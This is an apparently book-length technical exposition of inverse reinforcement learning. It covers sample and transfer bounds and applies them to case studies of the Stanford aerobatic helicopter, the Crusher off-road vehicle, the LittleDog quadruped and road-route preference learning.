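For many projects, the engineer only needs a program that does as well as the demonstrator. Suppose a driver's trips average 14 minutes and 0.8 left turns, and a route planner's trips between the same places average 14.1 minutes and 0.75 left turns. The planner's average cost exceeds hers by 0.1 − 0.05c minutes, where c is the weight on each left turn, in minutes. If c is 1, the planner is three seconds worse per trip, and if c is 2.5, it is a second and a half better. Both differences are small, so the engineer can accept the planner without finding out what c is.

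Abbeel and Ng proved the general version. Scale the features so that each lies between 0 and 1, and scale the unknown weights w so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. If a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's, its average total reward w · μ(π) satisfies

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last follows because the length of w is at most 1. The bound holds for every such w, including the true weights. The weights remain ambiguous, but that ambiguity can reduce performance on this task by at most ε.

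The demonstrator does not have to be optimal, because the guarantee compares the learner only with the demonstrator. A learner that matches a poor driver will drive about equally poorly.

The engineer has to estimate μ_E from a finite number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for errors in this estimate and half for the search for a matching policy. They bound the chance that the average of any one feature is too far off, then add up these chances over all k features. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrated trajectories m satisfies

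m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the bound is still large. The highest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of that maximum. For 15 features, a permitted loss of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 19,000 trajectories, whereas Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute trajectory for each driving style.

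The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and their other experiment suggests that it is much higher than it needs to be. On a simulated grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, the learner came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations. Programs that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more demonstrations or never came close. The bound also grows faster with the number of features than necessary. For 1,000 features and the same loss and confidence, it requires about 2.1 million trajectories, while a later bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, for an expert who is optimal under their model, requires about 34,000.

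More demonstrations do not help if they are unrepresentative. Zhou and Li's 10,000 demonstrations left out every trip the expert made through unsafe cells. Their average feature totals therefore did not estimate the expert's, and Abbeel and Ng's sample bound does not apply to them.

The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a linear combination of the features, because otherwise w · μ is not the total reward. In the highway simulator, a driver might spend 72 seconds in the right lane and then 48 seconds in the middle lane. A learner that changed lanes every few seconds could spend the same total time in each and, ignoring discounting, match the driver's position features exactly. A passenger who dislikes lane changes would still find the learner's ride much worse, because position features don't record lane changes.

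If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most e per step, the error adds at most 2e/(1 − γ) to the loss, because it can affect the totals of both policies. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the loss grows by up to 2 points out of a possible 100. A small omission at every step is therefore tolerable, but a large omission may not be, even if it affects only a few moments of driving.

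Finally, the guarantee covers only the conditions under which the demonstrator drove. On a new map, the planner has no demonstrated feature totals to match, so it needs a value for c. Sometimes the exact value doesn't matter, as every c from 1 to 2.5 favours an 11-minute route with no left turns over a 10-minute route with two. But if the slower route takes 14 minutes, the planner takes the left turns when c = 1 and avoids them when c = 2.5.

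### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Watching the demonstrator under other conditions can settle questions like this. In the earlier road map, drivers going from O to D behaved identically under the old costs and the shaped costs. Suppose a diversion now sends both roads out of O to B, while each road costs what it did before. Under the old costs, the first road totals 4 + 5 = 9 and the second 7 + 5 = 12. Under the shaped costs, the totals are 7 + 8 = 15 and 5 + 8 = 13. The road drivers choose at O now shows which costs they have.

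Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough to identify a noisily optimal demonstrator's reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues turned the condition for this into a computable test. Demonstrations in one environment leave one unknown per state, but the reward for each state and action must be the same in both environments. With 18 states and 5 actions, this gives 90 equations in 36 unknowns. In 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics, the equations always had rank 35, so only the constant remained undetermined.

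The test always fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the demonstrator does. A driver may be 10 points happier whenever the sun shines, but she cannot change the weather, so this never affects how she drives. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can reveal such a preference. Missing it is harmless as long as the driver still cannot control the weather. In their simulated grid with random wind, the reward stayed ambiguous, but after four experts under different winds, any reward that fitted their behavior also gave the optimal policy under new wind patterns.

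These results assume that the engineer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that they can be misleading with finite data. In its example, an expert gets a reward in one of two states. The expert's actions have no effect in the first environment and very little in the second. The two environments pass Rolland and colleagues' test, but the opposite of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a learner with the opposite reward tries to leave the rewarded state.

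Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are, using an angle θ between their sets of shaping terms. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. C can be extremely small, so the guarantee may require an unrealistically good fit. The pattern did appear in a simulated grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments more different, and the inferred rewards then transferred better to a south wind.

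Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward inferred from a single expert works reasonably well under sufficiently similar dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a small change in the dynamics can make the rewards that fit the expert's behavior disagree completely, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how far apart two candidate rewards can be. The limit excludes the very large shaping terms that the theorem allows.

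### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate

Collecting demonstrations is expensive, so it makes sense to choose the conditions carefully. Amin and Singh suggested asking a vehicle's operator to drive over several kinds of terrain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments when the reward is linear in known features. After trying each available environment in turn, the program estimates which one would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain and requests the next demonstration there.

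The loss across the available environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The loss in a new environment may also depend on weights that none of the available ones reveal. More demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error unless the engineer adds an environment that reveals those weights.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each program 100 demonstrations and then evaluated it in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss in any new environment, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100. In the "even" set, all ten training environments differed from one another by a similar amount, while in the "uneven" set some were much more alike than others.

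| How the program learned | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing well helped most when the environments were uneven. In the last two rows, the reward inferred from demonstrations in only one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. This is more surprising, because the usual argument for IRL is that a reward transfers better than a policy.

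Villin and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 random mazes. When the program chose mazes from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that took the mazes in turn did with 100. When it began by taking mazes in turn, it caught up only after about 60. The program that chose from the start often selected mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach. This inference works because the simulated expert follows the assumed noise model exactly. A person in a maze with no reachable goal would probably stop walking, and the program, which counts waiting as an action, might infer that the person likes to wait.

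## Flight tests: the aerobatic helicopter

Engineers can write down the exact dynamics of a simulated maze, but not those of a helicopter, which churns up the air it flies through. No textbook model predicts a helicopter's response to the controls from its dimensions alone. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers at Stanford University nevertheless got radio-controlled helicopters about 1.4 metres long to fly flips, loops and whole airshows under computer control. Arora and Doshi cite this work as an early application that drew much attention to IRL. In the researchers' own accounts, IRL played a smaller part, and much of the success depended on choices made by the engineers.

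*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) fitted a dynamics model to flight data and used it to learn hovering and some competition manoeuvres. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Coates and colleagues, 2004) used the same two steps to achieve sustained upside-down flight. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) attempted a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, steeply tilted, with its tail or nose pointing at the centre.

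### Fitting a dynamics model

The model for the flips and rolls came from five minutes of flying, in which a pilot moved each of the four controls back and forth at varying speeds. Two of the controls tilt the helicopter, one turns its nose, and one changes the thrust of the main rotor. The researchers fitted equations that predict the helicopter's accelerations from its current motion and the controls. The simplest equation, for rolling from side to side, is

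roll acceleration = B × (roll rate) + C × (sideways control) + D + noise

Linear regression on the flight data supplies the numbers B, C and D.

All the equations use directions fixed to the helicopter's body, such as forwards and to the right, instead of north and east. In these coordinates, once gravity is subtracted, the forces on the helicopter do not depend on where it is or which way up it is. The researchers could therefore collect all their data from upright flight, where their sensors were more accurate, and use the model for upside-down flight.

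They then designed a controller in simulation and flew it. If it failed, they added the new flight data, refitted the model and tried again. The first model was good enough for the flips and rolls, while the funnels took two rounds of this procedure.

### A cost made of squared errors

The controller minimised a cost with 24 features:

cost = w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + … + w₂₄e₂₄²

Some of the e's measure how far the helicopter is from a target trajectory in position, velocity, orientation or rate of rotation. The others are the control inputs, the changes in those inputs since the last time step, and running totals of past errors. The researchers specified the target trajectory by hand. For a flip, it was a 360-degree rotation in place.

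These choices remove most of the ambiguity about the reward before anyone looks at a demonstration. Only the ratios between 24 weights remain unknown. The cost also leaves little room for potential shaping because, as in the lane-keeping example, it has almost no terms that multiply an error by an input.

Several of the features have little to do with what a pilot wants. The first controllers switched the inputs rapidly between high and low values, which made the real helicopter unstable, so the researchers added the penalty on changes. They added the running totals because wind and errors in the model kept the helicopter off target. Without a running total of the heading error, the funnels had heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees, and the controllers often failed completely. A large weight on one of these features may therefore make up for a weakness in the model or the controller rather than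 reflect something the pilot cares about.

The researchers used differential dynamic programming to find a controller for a given set of weights. This method approximates the dynamics with linear equations around the current best trajectory, solves the resulting linear-quadratic problem exactly, and repeats around the new trajectory.

### Choosing the weights by hand

The weights determine how much of one error the controller accepts to reduce another. Abbeel and colleagues planned to learn them by IRL, so they recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which proposes new weights in each round. But the proposed weights were often unsafe to fly. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the result of a completed search, and a policy from an earlier round may be nothing like the pilot's. Flying a bad intermediate policy can destroy a helicopter, whereas running one in a highway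 simulator does no harm.

The researchers therefore chose the weights by hand, loosely following the algorithm. They found the features where the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's, adjusted the corresponding weights, and tried again, which took only a few rounds. For the flip, they spent about an hour adjusting the cost until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. The controller oscillated on the real helicopter, unlike the pilot, so they raised the penalty on changes in the inputs to produce the final controller. They reused the flip's weights for the roll.

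Arora and Doshi give a different account, in which IRL learned the pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and the resulting reward was then used to teach the helicopter. That was the original plan, but people chose the weights used in the flights. They made the same comparison with the pilot that the algorithm would have made, and they could also reject weights that looked dangerous. The flights support the general idea of adjusting a reward until the behaviour resembles a demonstration, but they are not a successful test of the algorithm.

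The helicopter was the first to complete all four manoeuvres autonomously. In a tail-in funnel with a radius of 5 metres, its position error was 1.5 metres over twelve circuits. Expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most. (This and the later position errors are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors.)

The helicopter flew closer to a perfect circle than the pilot did because its controller minimised the distance from that circle, which the researchers had supplied. The features are squared errors, so a controller that only matched the pilot's feature totals would have strayed from the circle about as much as the pilot did.

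### Inferring a target trajectory

Hand-written targets worked less well for other manoeuvres. No helicopter can flip in place, because when it is on its side the rotor pushes sideways and nothing holds it up. The hand-written target for the flip was so far from a possible flight that the solver at first failed to find a controller. The researchers had to start the solver on a fictitious model, in which the helicopter moves to the target almost automatically, and gradually blend in the real dynamics.

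Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2007) proposed learning the target trajectory from the pilot in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, and contrasted this with IRL, which takes a set of features as known and learns their weights. A single demonstration provides a target that a helicopter can fly, and videos on Stanford's project page show flips learned this way in June 2007. But the controller then also reproduces the pilot's mistakes. By September the researchers were combining several demonstrations, assuming that the pilot makes different mistakes each time.

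*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) sets out the full method, and *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes its use in practice. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best flights, usually about five.

Simple averaging of these flights would not work. Suppose the pilot flies the same loop twice, once slightly faster. At some moment the helicopter may be at the top of one loop and at the bottom of the other, and the average position is then the middle of the loop, where it never was. The method instead treats every demonstration as a distorted copy of one hidden target trajectory z:

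z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

The first equation requires a target that the helicopter can nearly fly. In it, f is a rough dynamics model and b(t) is a slowly changing correction to that model. In the second equation, y(j) is the j-th recorded moment of a demonstration, τ(j) is the corresponding moment in the target, and d(j) is how far the pilot has gradually drifted off position.

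The program alternates between two steps. It estimates the most likely target from a guess at the alignment τ, then uses that target to realign each demonstration. The realignment technique comes from speech recognition, where the same problem arises because people say a word at different speeds. The target has about twice as many time steps as a demonstration. Each recorded moment in a demonstration moves the alignment forward by one, two or three steps in the target, depending on how fast the pilot was flying at the time.

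The researchers also added advice by hand. For flips and rolls, they advised that the helicopter should stay in place, which they entered as if they had measured the target's position as zero, with some noise. A perfectly stationary flip is impossible, so the amount of noise controls how strictly the program follows the advice. For the airshow, they specified that loops should lie in a vertical plane. They didn't specify that loops should be round, but the inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's.

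The advice settles whether a deviation in the demonstrations was intended. A pilot may drift ten metres during a series of flips by mistake or on purpose, and the recorded positions are the same either way. This is a mild form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from errors. The Stanford team solved it with an assumption about good flying, which was easy to check in this case because they could ask the pilot.

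Selecting the better flights was another such judgement. It was probably less risky than leaving out the failures in Zhou and Li's grid experiment, because the helicopter's cost function penalises any departure from the target, so the controller does not need to learn which departures are dangerous.

### Why many rewards worked

After inferring a target, the researchers still had to choose weights for the reward function. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues reported that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well. They thought this was probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred target, which was often not true of the targets they had written by hand.

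A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose a controller has to trade off an error in height, h, against an error in the timing of the rotation, r, and that it minimises ah² + br². If the target is impossible, the helicopter can't reduce both errors to zero. Say that the best it can do is h + r = 1. The minimum is then at

h = b/(a + b) and r = a/(a + b)

With equal weights, both errors are 0.5. If a, the weight on height error, is nine times b, the weight on timing error, the height error falls to 0.1 and the timing error rises to 0.9. These are quite different flights, so an engineer who chooses the wrong weights gets a different manoeuvre from the one intended.

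If the helicopter can fly the target exactly, it can make both errors zero. The cost is then zero, which is the lowest possible value for any positive weights. Every reward with positive weights therefore has the same best flight, so an engineer who only wants that flight doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity about which reward the pilot has.

In practice, wind and flaws in the model keep the errors from ever being exactly zero. If a gust changes the constraint to h + r = 0.1, the weights again determine how the controller divides the error between h and r. But with any positive weights, neither error can exceed 0.1 when the cost is minimized, so the choice of weights matters much less than it did with the impossible target.

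This argument does not cover weights that make the controller unstable, as happened, for example, when the researchers gave a large weight to the running total of position errors. It also does not help with a new manoeuvre for which nobody has a flyable target. A planner would then have to decide which errors to accept, and the weights would matter again.

Abbeel and colleagues based their finding about the range of rewards on what they observed in their flights, not on a controlled comparison of different weights. The tic-toc provides some further evidence that the target was important. In this manoeuvre, the helicopter swings rapidly back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers repeatedly failed to fly it with a hand-written target, but succeeded on the first attempt with the inferred one. The new system also had a better dynamics model,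 which may explain part of the improvement.

### Learning the dynamics near the flown path

The rough model, based on about 20 minutes of flying, predicted aggressive manoeuvres poorly. Its vertical acceleration predictions were sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. Abbeel and colleagues thought the main problem was that the model described only the helicopter's own motion and rotor speed. It did not include the state of the surrounding air, which depends on what the helicopter has just done.

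They did not try to model the air. Once the demonstrations were aligned, they could compare what happened at the same point of the manoeuvre on each flight, when the airflow was probably similar. They fitted a separate model for each moment t, in which data from another moment t′ had the weight

exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

with σ between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from two seconds away count for only about 2 per cent as much as data from the moment itself. The resulting models are accurate near the flown path, but there is no reason to expect them to be accurate elsewhere.

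The helicopter case therefore differs from the proofs, which assume that the engineer knows the dynamics from the start. Errors in the dynamics model affect an inferred target less than an inferred reward, because the recorded flights show directly where the helicopter went. The model mainly smooths out differences between the flights.

During flight, the controller replanned the next two seconds 20 times per second. Its position error was 3.29 metres in the first autonomous airshow and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers refitted the dynamics model with added data from autonomous flights. Their procedure keeps the target and the reward fixed at this stage, so the improvement came from a better dynamics model. They had earlier proved guarantees for a similar procedure, assuming that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right. They considered this very unlikely for a helicopter,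 but the refitting still worked well.

Coates and colleagues also compared the new system with the 2006 one. During repeated rolls, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3. Because the target and the dynamics model both changed at once, their effects cannot be separated. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

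### Evidence about the pilot's reward

These flights are strong evidence that the control system worked, but very little evidence that the researchers had found the pilot's reward. If many different rewards produce good flights, a good flight cannot show which of them the pilot has. The researchers never needed to find out, and they did not test their weights against his preferences, which they could have done by, for example, asking him to choose between a flight with a large height error and one with a large heading error.

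Whether the later work counts as IRL depends on what one includes in the reward. *Technical Perspective* (2009), a commentary on the project in *Communications of the ACM*, describes it as IRL because the reward specifies both the desirable trajectories and the penalties for deviating from them. By this definition, the researchers learned the trajectories from the pilot and chose the penalties themselves. The researchers' own 2010 paper presents the method under the heading of learning a reward function, but also distinguishes it from IRL, which extracts a reward "rather than a trajectory".

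The emergency landings illustrate the difference between copying a pilot's behaviour and pursuing the same aims. If a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can land it by *autorotation*, in which air flowing past the falling helicopter keeps the rotor turning. Just above the ground, the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to land softly. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) presented the first controller to do this autonomously.

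The researchers divided the landing into three phases. In the glide, the controller held the rotor at 1,150 revolutions per minute while the helicopter moved forwards at 8 metres per second and down at 5, all typical values from the pilot's own glides. At 9 metres above the ground, the helicopter began to slow down, following a target based on the pilot's best demonstration. From half a metre, the controller kept it level until touchdown. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage. This is a good record, though a controller that failed one time in ten would still have about a 7 per cent chance of 25 successes in a row.

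The researchers slowed the pilot's best demonstration down by hand instead of copying it exactly. The pilot preferred to approach fast, because he could judge his height accurately and convert the extra speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer was worse than he was at sensing height but better at sensing rotor speed, so a slower approach was safer for it. The goal was presumably a safe landing in both cases, but the best way to achieve it differed. A reward should in principle be more useful here than a copy of the pilot's behaviour, since a planner could use it to work out the best landing for its own sensors. In this case, however, the researchers recognised the difference and made the adjustment themselves.

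They did something similar for *chaos*, which many consider the hardest manoeuvre in helicopter aerobatics. The helicopter flips over and over in place while spinning about its vertical axis at more than 300 degrees per second. The computer flew it after the pilot had demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers rewrote the dynamics so that the direction of the nose no longer mattered, removed that direction from the cost, and set the rate of spin to 320 degrees per second. The apparent transfer came from these changes rather than from a reward that explained the flips and also implied chaos.

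## Field trials: off-road vehicles, parking and legged robots

The Stanford helicopter flew with hand-chosen weights, but between 2006 and 2010 several ground robots drove or walked with weights that a program had fitted to demonstrations. In some of these trials, engineers also ran the same robot with a hand-tuned cost function, which gives a fairer test of the fitting.

The largest trials used Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes its task as travelling safely between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart as quickly as possible. This involves trade-offs, such as how far to drive through bushes to avoid a small ditch.

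### From terrain to costs

Crusher's software divided the ground into cells, gave each cell a positive cost and looked for the path to the next waypoint with the lowest total cost. The costs came from two maps. Engineers prepared an overhead map in advance from satellite images and aerial laser scans, using features such as colour, texture and elevation. During the drive, the vehicle's cameras and laser scanners supplied a more detailed map of the ground nearby, with features such as the height of the tallest object in a cell and the density of material at wheel and hull height.

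Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, explain how a program fitted the costs. The engineers fixed the features and the planner. In the simplest version, the program then learned only the weights w in

cost of a cell = exp(w · f)

where f lists the cell's features. The exponential keeps every cost positive and allows a very wide range of costs. The program could also add a few simple decision trees as extra features.

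The fitting method extends maximum margin planning. In each round, the program plans a path between the endpoints of every example. It then raises the cost of terrain types that the planned path crosses more than the example does, and lowers the cost of those that the example crosses more.

This form of cost rules out potential shaping, because a cell has the same cost whichever direction Crusher crosses it. The overall scale of the costs is still ambiguous, but this is harmless as long as the planner uses only one map.

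The fitted costs depend on what the demonstrator is trying to do. In *Learning to Search* (2009), Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell trained a program on three sets of paths across the same satellite image. One set kept the distance short, one stayed on roads and one stayed near trees. The program produced a very different cost map from each.

### Imperfect examples

For the overhead map, a person drew example paths on the images. For the onboard map, three safety operators drove Crusher by remote control, producing about 3 kilometres of examples over several months. Both kinds of example contained mistakes, and Silver and colleagues had to decide which deviations to ignore.

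People often give obstacles more room than necessary. Suppose someone draws a path through 12 cells of uniform grass when a direct path would cross only 10. No positive cost for grass can give the longer path a lower total cost. In each round, the basic method lowers the cost of grass 12 times and raises it 10 times, so the cost keeps falling. Silver and colleagues therefore gave the two paths equal total weight. The adjustments become 12/12 and 10/10, which cancel, so the cost of grass doesn't change. In one of their examples, this made the cost of grass about 12 per cent higher and let the planner reproduce a second path that it had missed.

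Small errors in drawing the example paths can also affect what the program learns. Two paths that ran slightly too close to some trees led it to assign trees too low a penalty. Silver and colleagues let the program replace each example with the lowest-penalty path inside a narrow corridor around it, and the average penalty for trees tripled. A corridor that was too wide removed useful information as well as noise, so they chose the width by testing on examples the program had not seen.

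A driver may enter a dead end, notice it and turn round. The recording then makes it look as if the driver wanted to take the long way round before seeing the obstruction. To find such moments, the program fitted a flexible cost function to one drive and discarded the moments that fitted much worse than the rest. Discarding about 10 per cent of one drive slightly improved predictions on others.

This filter assumes that a driver is consistent within a drive and that any odd moments are mistakes. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that an odd moment might be correct driving that the features or the planner cannot represent, and suggested that an engineer review what the filter removes. This review seems important for a vehicle that rarely meets its worst hazards, because the filter could remove correct responses to them.

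### The overhead map against a hand-tuned one

At a site of about 60 square kilometres, a team member who had not worked on the overhead maps drew a set of test paths. Ratliff and colleagues scored how far the planner deviated from these paths on a scale from 0 to 1. The deviation averaged 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the hand-tuned map.

A timed comparison on a smaller site helps explain the difference. An engineer spent 40 minutes training a terrain classifier and 20 minutes choosing a cost for each class, and the resulting map scored 0.56, where lower is better. A map learned from example paths, which took 12 minutes to draw, scored 0.43. When the learning program had only the classifier's output, it scored 0.52. On this site, access to the original features therefore accounted for 0.09 of the improvement, and better weights for the other 0.04.

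The team also drove two courses with each map. The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard perception system, which at that time used a hand-tuned cost function.

| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First course, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
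| Second course, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second course, no overhead map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further but incurred 23 per cent less cost on the first course and 15 per cent less on the second. This is good evidence that its routes were safer by the engineers' own standard, although Crusher ran each course only once with each map. It later drove more than 600 kilometres with learned overhead maps in tests monitored by the programme's sponsor.

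### The onboard map and the choice of planner

Over more than three years, engineers had changed the structure of the onboard cost function 145 times and its parameters more than 300 times. These changes took hundreds of hours by Silver and colleagues' estimate, while collecting the demonstrations took a few hours.

Crusher had two planners. A long-range planner found a path to the waypoint without accounting for how the vehicle steers. A short-range planner chose among movements that Crusher could make, and used the long-range planner for the rest of the route. Silver and colleagues fitted one cost function using the long-range planner and two using the short-range one. For the second short-range cost function, they first replaced each example with the short-range planner's most similar movement, chosen by a rule of thumb. They then drove 295 legs between waypoints with each cost function,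 over 150 kilometres in all. The numbers of safety stops below are calculated from the averages they report.

| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Safety stops in 295 legs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | about 8 |
| Fitted with the long-range planner | 3.34 | about 16 |
| Fitted with the short-range planner | 3.28 | about 10 |
| Fitted with the short-range planner and adjusted examples | 3.39 | about 9 |

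The last version drove about 5 per cent faster than the hand-tuned one and put less strain on the motors and suspension. Its safety record was similar, but there were too few stops to rule out a moderate difference in risk.

The version fitted with the long-range planner needed twice as many stops as the hand-tuned one. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose swerving round a rock adds 1 to the cost of a path for the long-range planner, but 3 for the short-range planner, which has to make a wider turn. The demonstrators always swerve. With the long-range planner, a cost of 2 for the rock is enough to explain this. If the engineer then uses that cost with the short-range planner, driving over the rock costs 2 and avoiding it costs 3, so Crusher drives over it. Fitting with the short-range planner would have pushed the rock's cost above 3.

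The lane-keeping controller with the wrong value of b had the same problem, because the inferred cost worked only with the model used to infer it. Crusher's fitted costs are poor evidence of how much the operators disliked rocks, because the costs depended on the engineers' choice of planner, which did not affect the operators' preferences.

### How replanning limits the damage

Crusher's engineers supplied the waypoints, so the program never had to learn where the vehicle should go. Every cell has a positive cost, so driving in circles only adds to the total. The planner therefore heads for the waypoint whatever the weights are, and a wrong weight can only make it choose a worse route.

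How much worse depends on the size of the error. Suppose the learned cost of every cell is at least the true cost and at most twice the true cost. Let P be the path that the planner chooses and P* the path that is really best. Then

true(P) ≤ learned(P) ≤ learned(P*) ≤ 2 × true(P*)

The middle step holds because P minimizes the learned cost. The chosen route therefore has at most twice the cost of the best one, even if every weight is somewhat wrong.

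Crusher also replanned continually from its current position, using what its sensors had just detected. In one run without an overhead map, it made several poor choices and had to backtrack, but each new plan still led to the goal. A program that copies steering commands does not replan toward a goal, and Ratliff and colleagues point out that small errors in predicting single actions can add up to a sequence that never reaches a distant goal.

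Replanning doesn't help once a vehicle has rolled into a ditch. If the true cost of a cell is 1,000 and the learned cost is 10, the factor in the bound rises from 2 to at least 100, and the bound then guarantees very little. Crusher relied on a human operator to stop it in such cases.

### Parking and preferences about movement

Crusher's learned costs described where to drive but not how to drive, such as whether to turn gently. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) addressed how to drive, using a robotic car, in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*. They kept the planner's list of costs fixed and inferred the relative weights from a few demonstrated trajectories.

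This leaves much less to infer than learning a cost for every kind of terrain would. A parking lot is a sensible place to try it because most of the surface is equally easy to drive on. Silver and colleagues thought a robot should eventually learn both kinds of preference together. *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (Silver, 2010) extended the work to driving styles and preferences between manoeuvres.

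### Teaching a legged robot at two levels

A person can drive a car or draw a path, but would struggle to specify every footstep of a four-legged robot crossing rocks. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (2007), Kolter, Abbeel and Ng instead asked for two simpler kinds of advice. Their robot, LittleDog, weighs about 3 kilograms and has 12 motors. One planner chose a path for its body, and a second chose footsteps along that path.

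An expert specified one body path across a training terrain. The expert also looked for places where the robot had stepped badly and marked a better foothold, 20 times in all. The whole process took about 10 minutes. Each correction gives a set of constraints on the reward:

w · φ(marked foothold) ≥ w · φ(other foothold) + 1 − slack

Each alternative foothold within reach adds one such constraint, so a single click yields many comparisons. As in maximum margin planning, the program penalises large weights and slack.

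*The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) lists 25 features, 20 of which describe the slope and roughness of the ground at four scales. The others include the distance from the desired foothold and the size of the triangle formed by the three stationary feet. The engineers also assumed that the reward for a body position is the average reward of the footholds around it. This let the program fit both planners with the same weights, although an average can hide a single excellent foothold.

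Kolter and colleagues then tested the robot on the training terrain and on a harder one. The table gives crossing times in seconds.

| Advice used | Training terrain | Harder terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Body path and footsteps | 31.03 | 35.25 |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 | 45.70 |
| Body path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.25 | fell |

The robot took a roundabout route over the harder terrain when it learned from footstep advice alone. When it learned from path advice alone, it fell even on the training terrain, which it had crossed without any learning. A demonstration at one level can evidently produce weights that work badly at the other. Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning controllers by hand, and none did significantly better than the learned controller. They did not report crossing times for the hand-tuned versions.

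Replanning was important here too. Before the robot started, the software spent about five seconds calculating the best route from every position on the terrain, so a robot that strayed could look up a new route immediately. The robot could also lower its feet and regain its balance after a slip. In a separate test on four terrains, Kolter and Ng found that the robot completed 78 of 80 runs with all its stabilising routines, but only 37 of 80 without the routine that detects a loss of balance and recovers. This test concerned slips rather than wrong weights, but it shows that the robot needed more than a good cost function to cross reliably.

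The learned costs generally favoured flat ground over ground near an edge. Kolter and Ng wrote that the exact trade-offs were hard to evaluate except through the robot's performance. The expert was judging which footholds would suit a small robot, and may never have known exactly how much slope to accept in exchange for a wider stance.

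## Trip records: learning drivers' route preferences

Road routing fits the assumptions of IRL better than cross-country driving does. A digital map lists the road segments and the permitted moves between them, so an engineer knows every state and action in advance. The dynamics are nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left almost always ends up in the street on the left. The destination is usually clear from where the trip ends. Phones and taxis also record far more trips than Crusher's three operators could drive.

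Learning road costs is also more practical than copying drivers' turns, because one set of costs works for every destination. A policy needs a separate instruction for each pair of current location and destination, and a map with 200 million road segments has 40 quadrillion such pairs. With costs, an engineer can store one number for each move and run an ordinary shortest-path search whenever someone asks for directions.

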